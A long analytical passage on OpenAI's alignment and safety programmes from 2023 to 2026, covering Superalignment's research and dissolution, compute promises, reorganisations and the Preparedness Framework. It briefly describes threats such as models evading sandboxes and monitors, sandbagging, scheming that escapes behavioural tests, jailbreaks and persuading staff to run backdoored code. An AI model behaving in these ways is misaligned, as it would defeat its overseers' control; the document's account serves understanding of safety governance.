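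To measure how much the autoencoder missed, the team replaced GPT-4's activity at that layer with the reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of how much a reconstruction preserves, but that measure uses wiping out the activity altogether as its baseline, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Many latents also had no clear meaning. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents.

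OpenAI published this work on 6 June 2024, after the Superalignment team ended. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that Sutskever and Leike, both listed as authors, had left the company within the past month. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi, also a colleague, for supporting the project after the two men left.

Other researchers soon applied the design to numerical representations of astronomy and computer science abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They again found that error fell smoothly as the number of latents grew, but doubling the number cut error by only about 8%. Gao and colleagues had written that researchers still needed to learn which measures tracked practical value, and Nanda and colleagues later ran into the same problem at Google DeepMind.

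### CriticGPT

The other late paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, was about helping people check AI's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The paper also came out in June 2024, after the team had ended, and credits the team's scalable oversight group.

The 2022 work on criticism had used short summaries. McAleese and colleagues moved to programming tasks from ChatGPT's training data, where even paid reviewers might not notice a mistake, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing about at least one real bug in it. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

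Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally. The human critics came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They typically reported five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought the humans did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and sometimes because they didn't know the software library involved. Expert programmers might have done better than these paid reviewers.

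CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial ones more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer false claims. They contributed mainly by removing its mistakes, which requires them to tell real bugs from nonexistent ones.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. It still found hundreds of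 errors that the first contractors had missed.

This is better evidence for scalable oversight than the 2022 experiment, because the errors were in material OpenAI actually used. But the code samples were mostly short, and the team lacked the resources to test whether training ChatGPT with these better reviews would improve it. The team also did not go on to the later rounds of recursive reward modelling. Using a trained critic was one of the four earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned in 2026, none of which scored above 0.23 on chat preferences.

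### The Fast Grants

In December 2023, the month of the weak-to-strong paper, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, launched a $10 million fund for outside research. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. On his website For Our Posterity (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped organise the programme, asked for applications by 18 February. OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the deadline.

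The listed topics closely followed the team's own research: weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability (including a possible AI lie detector) and scalable oversight. OpenAI also invited work on honesty, evaluations, resistance to attacks, and whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer.

The launch shows how much money was on offer, but not who received it or how much the fund paid out. OpenAI's share is also unclear. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

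### A real threat, or convenient experiments?

The programme arguably worked backward from a threat. Leike and Sutskever started from a superintelligent system that people couldn't supervise and asked what OpenAI would need before one existed. Burns and colleagues then looked for an experiment that resembled that situation, listed how it differed, and tested one of the differences, with results that weakened their own case. Prompting the largest student models with a few labelled examples was easier than basic fine-tuning and worked about as well, but they concentrated on fine-tuning because they expected it to carry over better to superhuman models. They warned that alignment researchers who run experiments often favour what is useful today over what resembles the future problem.

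The opposing case is that the team chose which parts of the threat to study based on convenience. Burns and colleagues wrote that their set-up had the advantage of working with any pair of models and any task, and that it gave fast results because it needed no human participants. OpenAI told machine learning experts that aligning superintelligence was a "tractable machine learning problem", and promised "lots of low-hanging fruit" in its grant announcement. CriticGPT used ChatGPT's data and contractors to improve a process OpenAI already relied on. Wentworth's complaint about searching under the streetlight fits these choices fairly well.

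Both accounts are partly right. The threat determined which problems the team studied, and ease of study strongly influenced which experiments came first. The clearest sign of this is that none of these four papers involved training a deliberately misaligned model to see whether the team's methods would catch it. Leike and Sutskever had made that their third step, and it was the step that dealt most directly with deception. CriticGPT came closest, but its planted faults were in code, not in a model. However, the team lasted only ten months of its planned four years, so it may not have got that far.

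## The end of the Superalignment team and the reorganisations of 2024 to 2026

The Superalignment team effectively lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders, in November 2023, four months after OpenAI announced the team. Sutskever was also on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and he voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article, he had told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he gave up his board seat.

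Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They denied some press reports that he was still leading the team remotely, and said he had no access to its work after November. They also said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

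### The departures of May 2024

Fortune (2024) reported Sutskever's and Leike's departures on 15 May 2024. Leike explained his in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat ...". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, was sometimes short of compute, and was finding its research harder to do.

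On the same day, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would merge it into its wider research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Some of their projects still led to papers that June, on sparse autoencoders and CriticGPT.

Other safety researchers were leaving too. Kahn counted at least six from various teams in the preceding months, and ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* lists John Schulman, who had co-written the 2022 plan, among those who left in August. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

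Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. "Theorising" is a little unfair to a team that mostly ran experiments, but Altman and Brockman were proposing a real change of direction, which was to start from the next model instead of working backward from superintelligence.

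By the end of May OpenAI had also created a safety group led by board members, including Altman. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* noted concerns that this meant OpenAI was policing itself.

### What happened to the 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Kahn's sources told him that the team never got it, and instead received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter.

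Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total use never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

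Five sources said that the trouble got worse after the board crisis, while a sixth said that it had affected the team from the start. If the sixth is right, Sutskever's fall from favour can't fully explain it.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so vague. One source said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and offered three ways of reading it. They can be compared by taking all the compute that OpenAI's July 2023 supply could provide in one year as 100%:

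| Reading | Total owed over four years | Owed by May 2024, after ten months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% each year | 80% | about 17% |
| 5% each year | 20% | about 4% |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 20% | about 1% or 2% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute by May 2024 and still have been on schedule. Waiting would have been a strange way to run a four-year research programme, since early experiments help researchers decide which large ones are worth running. It would have been easier for OpenAI, though, because the fixed amount would be a smaller share of its growing compute supply by the fourth year.

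The promise was also unclear about who would get the compute. In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was giving to safety research, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Kwon wrote that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company rather than to one team. Altman posted much the same the next day.

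Kwon had a point, because in the 2023 announcement OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" without giving it sole claim to the compute. However, OpenAI had reserved that compute for aligning superintelligence, and Kwon and Altman now spoke of safety in general. That could include stopping people from misusing ChatGPT, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new programme. OpenAI could therefore meet much of the 2024 version of the promise with work it would have done anyway. Altman also left out of his post the limit to compute secured by July 2023, so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of everything OpenAI had. Because Kwon answered yes, the senators' question about the actual percentage no longer strictly applied, and his answer on this point gave no figure.

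Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They didn't say how much compute the team received, or how much other teams used for aligning superintelligence, which would count under the original wording. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

OpenAI's leaders very probably denied compute to the Superalignment team, which they had called their main bet, while the team was using far less than a fifth of the July 2023 supply. Leike complained of the shortage under his own name, and several people independently told Kahn about the refusals.

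### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. Neither seems to have done much technical alignment research, but many people took the closures as further evidence that the company was abandoning alignment.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI's executives and board. Miles Brundage, who led it, was concerned with how ready OpenAI was to manage increasingly powerful AI, and how ready the world was to do so, partly by regulating companies like OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits this team and its predecessor, Policy Research, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. The two teams also led the work on OpenAI's first system cards, the reports that describe a model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them.

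Brundage left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Its economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage arranged for Mission Alignment to take over some of the projects.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told the executives and board much of what he thought they needed to hear. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also encouraged people to work on safety there. His account therefore gives little support to the idea that OpenAI closed the team to get rid of a critic. But a colleague who had worked closely with him on policy later resigned too, having concluded that the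 same goals would be easier to pursue elsewhere now that Brundage and the team were gone.

Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its head. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of the team's closure in February 2026. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A spokesperson told Ropek (2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*) that the reorganisation was routine for a fast-moving company. The spokesperson said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, but couldn't say where.

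Ropek's TechCrunch article described Mission Alignment as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment, and supported this by quoting OpenAI's Alignment Research blog and a job advertisement for an Alignment team. The blog and advertisement almost certainly belonged to a different group. The website Ftrain quotes another version of the article's opening, in which Mission Alignment's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to its own employees. If that version is right, OpenAI lost very little alignment research when it closed Mission Alignment, and the blog and advertisement are evidence that a separate team was doing such research and trying to hire.

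Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI as well, and gave no specific reason. *OpenAI's chief futurist announces his departure* (Lü, 2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai, adds that Achiam's February move had ended his power to review new products before release. Lü names no source for this, and such a power is hard to reconcile with a team that handled communication.

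### The changes of July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the Safety Systems group since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke's work had covered model alignment as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. At least some alignment work had therefore continued in Safety Systems after 2024. Stan adds that the reorganisation was the second in under two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader.

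A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and had described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

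Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams had each taken responsibility for one kind of danger. The disagreement was over whether they still made up a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overview of all the dangers, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain had one.

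### Was alignment work cut or spread through the company?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that a separate safety team is a poor way to make models safer. Holmes considered this possibility in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, soon after the Superalignment team ended and OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its main research arm. The argument is reasonable because an alignment method protects users only if the people training the models adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt one that a close colleague developed. InstructGPT, for instance, reached customers quickly because it also improved the product. The Superalignment team had its own name, leaders and deadline, but still couldn't get the chips it asked for.

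Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers spread across product and training teams answer to managers with other goals. When a launch and a long-term alignment project need the same chips, the project may have nobody senior to argue for it. Kahn's sources said this happened to the Superalignment team after Sutskever left, and it would presumably be worse for researchers who no longer had a team.

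The evidence that OpenAI cut the programme is strongest for 2024. OpenAI was already restricting the programme by refusing requests for compute before it dissolved the team. Integration also can't explain the resignations, and the people who left took some of the research with them. Leike and Kirchner, for example, returned to weak-to-strong generalisation in a 2026 study that Anthropic published. The researchers who stayed no longer belonged to a team with a deadline for aligning superintelligence.

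The evidence that OpenAI cut alignment research is much weaker for 2025 and 2026. Mission Alignment was a small team with a different job, and the merger under Glaese changed who made the decisions but is not evidence that anyone had fewer resources. OpenAI had returned to publishing research on misaligned models in 2025, and in August 2026 it listed further alignment research among its responses to that summer's incidents. Most likely, OpenAI cut back its separate programme for superintelligence in 2024 but kept studying alignment in the models it was training and selling.

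## The Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2025: research organised by named dangers

When the Superalignment team ended in May 2024, OpenAI already had a second programme for severe risks. It had announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry on 26 October 2023, less than four months after announcing Superalignment. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that Superalignment would work on alignment and Preparedness would "identify, track and prepare for" severe risks from misuse. But the Preparedness team's list of dangers also included a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own, so the division wasn't strict.

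Another difference was that Preparedness could test the newest model directly, while Superalignment's researchers needed stand-ins for systems nobody had built. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), written for a US Senate forum, Mądry said he wanted to move discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements", though his team would still need scenarios to decide what to measure.

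OpenAI asked the public how someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best answers. It received hundreds of entries. The winners described setting off a financial crisis, interfering with radio frequencies to crash planes and tampering with patients' medicine, among other things. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. OpenAI replied that it was already studying AI's persuasiveness and would share more soon.

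### The first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, named four categories of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. For CBRN threats, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave meaningful help to experts making a known weapon, and a High model gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. A Critical model could help anyone, trained or not, or could carry out the whole process itself if connected to the right equipment.

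Each model would get two scores per category. The pre-mitigation score was for the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form OpenAI knew how to produce, including versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse. The post-mitigation score came from the same tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation scores were Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were High or lower. If a model's pre-mitigation score was High, OpenAI also had to protect its weights better against theft.

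The Preparedness team had to repeat the tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. It also had to forecast when models would reach higher levels, and to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. OpenAI promised independent audits of the scores, regular safety drills and a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers not yet on the list.

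Only one rule dealt with alignment. It required OpenAI, when guarding against a model with a Critical pre-mitigation score, to have "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start tasks at that level of danger unless explicitly told to. OpenAI didn't explain what evidence would be enough. The document's test results were only examples, with "X%" in place of figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that this version exceeded his expectations but was vague in several places, and that its Critical thresholds seemed too high.

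### What changed in April 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it was revising the framework, and it published the second version on 15 April. OpenAI said its models had so far been safe to release because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm. It expected that to change soon, so it would need reliable safeguards. It was also releasing improved models more often, so it needed tests it could run automatically.

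The new version counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the capability.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the level defined above.
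4. **Net new:** people couldn't already cause this harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Dangers that meet all five become Tracked Categories, which OpenAI must measure for every major release. Others can become Research Categories. For these OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve the science of measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The revision rearranged the list as follows:

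| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research Category |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Categories |
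| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests); undermining safeguards | No separate category | Research Categories |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Neither |
| Unknown unknowns | A continuing search | Neither |

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had not affected its decisions. The remaining levels are High, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for those that create a new kind of threat.

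| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Security; protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Security; protection against misuse for outside release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
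| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Security |

OpenAI had no safeguards to specify for Critical models. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

A release goes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
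2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. A Safeguards Report records this and estimates the remaining risk.
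4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The group has no veto. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, and can make decisions without it.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out any rated above "medium". The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score with safeguards in place. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with a dangerous capability if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

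The bigger change was in how OpenAI judged safeguards. In 2023 it had planned to repeat the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it now called that approach flawed. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, explains why. A model usually refuses a dangerous question when a tester asks it directly, but a determined user can find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal. A low score on the second round of tests might therefore mean only that the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

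### How a category creates research

Each danger named in the framework gives OpenAI's staff a series of research tasks. In biology, the threat model is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. Specialists wrote tests of how much a model would help at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen. If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users or limiting access to trusted customers.

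Somebody then has to show that each safeguard works. They could test refusals by measuring how much effort an expert needs to find a jailbreak, and monitoring by measuring how many harmful requests the system catches and how quickly staff act on them. None of this requires understanding the model's goals, so the biology category leads to a lot of safety research but little alignment research. Such work also had other sources. OpenAI had set up a $1 million cybersecurity grant programme by October 2023, before it published a framework.

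Cybersecurity creates more demand for alignment research. A High rating in this category calls for protection against misalignment because a model that can hack well might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it internally. OpenAI can argue that it has this protection by making one or more of five claims: that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

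OpenAI suggests that a team could support the claim about oversight by training a hostile agent and counting how often the monitor detects it. This is close to the stress test that Leike and Sutskever had planned as the third step of Superalignment. A programme built around hacking could therefore lead to some of the same experiments as one built around superintelligence.

AI self-improvement is closer to Superalignment's original concern, but a High rating in that category requires only better security. The Research Categories on autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards cover more of the alignment problem, but they have no thresholds of their own, so OpenAI has no deadline for that research. Under the rule on Critical capabilities, OpenAI would have to stop development if it lacked better safeguards. It therefore has a strong reason to invent them early, but the rule doesn't require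 it to start.

### Persuasion: what happened when OpenAI dropped a category

In the 2023 version, a Medium model could persuade people about as well as a typical newspaper opinion piece or an ordinary conversation. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI was also concerned about cost, because a model at any of these levels could produce equally persuasive material almost for free.

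OpenAI sketched tests of whether AI-written articles changed people's political beliefs more than human-written ones, and whether a model could raise more money for charity. In other tests, which were closer to misalignment, ChatGPT would try to get employees to run code with a hidden backdoor or copy a model's weights to a new location. OpenAI also explained that a model that reached High would need safeguards that reduced the risk to Medium before release, and enough security to stop groups such as foreign propagandists from stealing it.

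In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but it didn't go through them one by one. Doing so gives a mixed result:

- **Plausible:** persuasion probably passes, since OpenAI had itself described how a persuasive model could affect elections.
- **Measurable:** this is doubtful at the higher levels. OpenAI had been rating models on persuasion, but an AI safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. It is difficult to imagine a laboratory test for a country-wide change agent.
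- **Severe:** OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm in explaining the decision. A manipulated election could do great damage, but it's hard to express that damage in deaths or dollars.
- **Net new:** persuasion arguably passes. Propaganda existed in 2021, but a large fall in its cost counts as new under this criterion.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** this is the weakest point. A campaign takes time to work, and opponents can answer it.

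Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the last criterion was the only technical reason for excluding persuasion. He objected that persuasion could be very hard to reverse, because the people persuaded would no longer want to reverse it. This is a good argument about a Critical model but less convincing about a Medium one, whose claims other people can still dispute. Stein-Perlman agreed with dropping the category. He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but not so worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI's tests had focused on.

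The criteria give OpenAI a reasonable case for no longer tracking persuasion, but they don't explain why persuasion didn't become a Research Category. OpenAI created those categories for dangers that fail the criteria, including ones that researchers can't yet measure properly. It put nuclear weapons there partly because it couldn't fully study them without access to classified information.

As a result, OpenAI no longer had to test models for persuasiveness before release, forecast their progress or add safeguards if they reached High. It also didn't have to develop threat models or better tests for persuasion. Some related work stayed in the framework, because the Research Category on undermining safeguards includes deception and the one on long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). OpenAI also said it would continue to study persuasion,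 ban political manipulation with its products and investigate influence operations.

The timing drew suspicion because recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion, one level below the level that would have required safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their models approached them. However, a Medium score doesn't show that OpenAI was about to face a restriction, because Medium meant a model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece, while the next level meant it was comparable to a country-wide change agent.

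OpenAI returned to the subject because of European law. When it dropped the persuasion category, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code listed harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 accordingly names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. The definition covers influence operations and election interference, much as the old category did.

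But OpenAI didn't bring back the old levels. For each of the other three risks, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability. It has no such tiers for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. The law made OpenAI address manipulation again, but didn't restore the research task of measuring how persuasive each model was before releasing it.

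### Disputes over the 2025 version

Stein-Perlman thought the new framework was clearer than the old one and much better on misalignment. But he found some of the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and pointed out that only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggered them. He tentatively wanted a High rating in self-improvement to trigger them too, at least for models that OpenAI used internally. Elsewhere, the framework suggests that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category would need a report on misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response".

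He also noticed that the cybersecurity rule was ambiguous, because it might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The ambiguity mattered in practice ten months later, in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. California's new law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so OpenAI could face fines if the accusation was right.

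OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The text partly supports this reading, because its description of the risk mentions hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation is possible but not the most natural one, and the company could have clarified the rule before the release.

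OpenAI's evidence was also weaker than its conclusion. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. It had been more cautious about hacking, where it treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under either reading. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned in July 2026 whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place.

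Even when it clearly applies, the rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this phrase would suit any level of danger. He was especially concerned that OpenAI might rely on behavioural tests, or on the record of earlier models, to show that a new model was aligned. A scheming model could take harmful actions so rarely that none occurred during testing.

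OpenAI's procedure requires staff to set a minimum standard for each safeguard, but OpenAI didn't promise to publish those standards, so outsiders can't tell whether they are demanding. OpenAI could reply that publishing one figure for all future models would have been arbitrary. It also described its examples as illustrative and said that many of the techniques needed further research, which is a reasonable description of the science in 2025.

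Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Goldman and Kahn reported that he was referring to tests of fine-tuned models. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for misuse, whereas the 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning mainly as something to consider if OpenAI releases a model's weights. Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which it wasn't strictly required to have.

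OpenAI also dropped its 2023 promise of independent audits. It now offers outside testing only when it decides that a release warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible". Its list of changes mentions the reduced emphasis on safety drills, but not the changes to audits or fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had ignored both promises, and defends the new wording on outside review as "weaker but more honest". If he is right, dropping the promises ended little research that was actually taking place. But it made it harder for critics to hold the company to a specific standard.

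The clause about rivals also caused alarm. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". But OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that relaxing its rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good, although he didn't trust OpenAI to keep the last promise. Mowshowitz also understood the reasoning, but wanted a trusted outsider to judge whose safeguards were stronger.

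Mowshowitz's deeper objection was to organising safety by named dangers at all. The framework protects against threats that people can describe and measure in advance, and he doubted this would work against a system smarter than people, which could cause harm in a way nobody had listed. He therefore regretted the loss of the "unknown unknowns" category. Stein-Perlman welcomed its removal and said OpenAI had ignored it. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI counted its 2023 competition as part of its work on unknown unknowns. But it is hard to build a test for a danger nobody has identified, and OpenAI now relies on reviewing its categories as it learns more.

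By August 2026 OpenAI had accepted part of this criticism. After finding that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its next major statement on the subject, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research to internal use to public release.

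## Biology and cybersecurity, 2023 to 2026: studies, partners and grants

In both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has spent money on measuring how much its models add to the danger, building safeguards around those models, helping outsiders defend themselves, and selling and investing in related products. Measurement and safeguards address the risk from OpenAI's own models. Helping outsiders can also protect people from other companies' models, and the products and investments may earn back what they cost. OpenAI's published work on biology began with an experiment, while its cybersecurity work grew into a line of products.

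### Does GPT-4 help people plan a biological attack?

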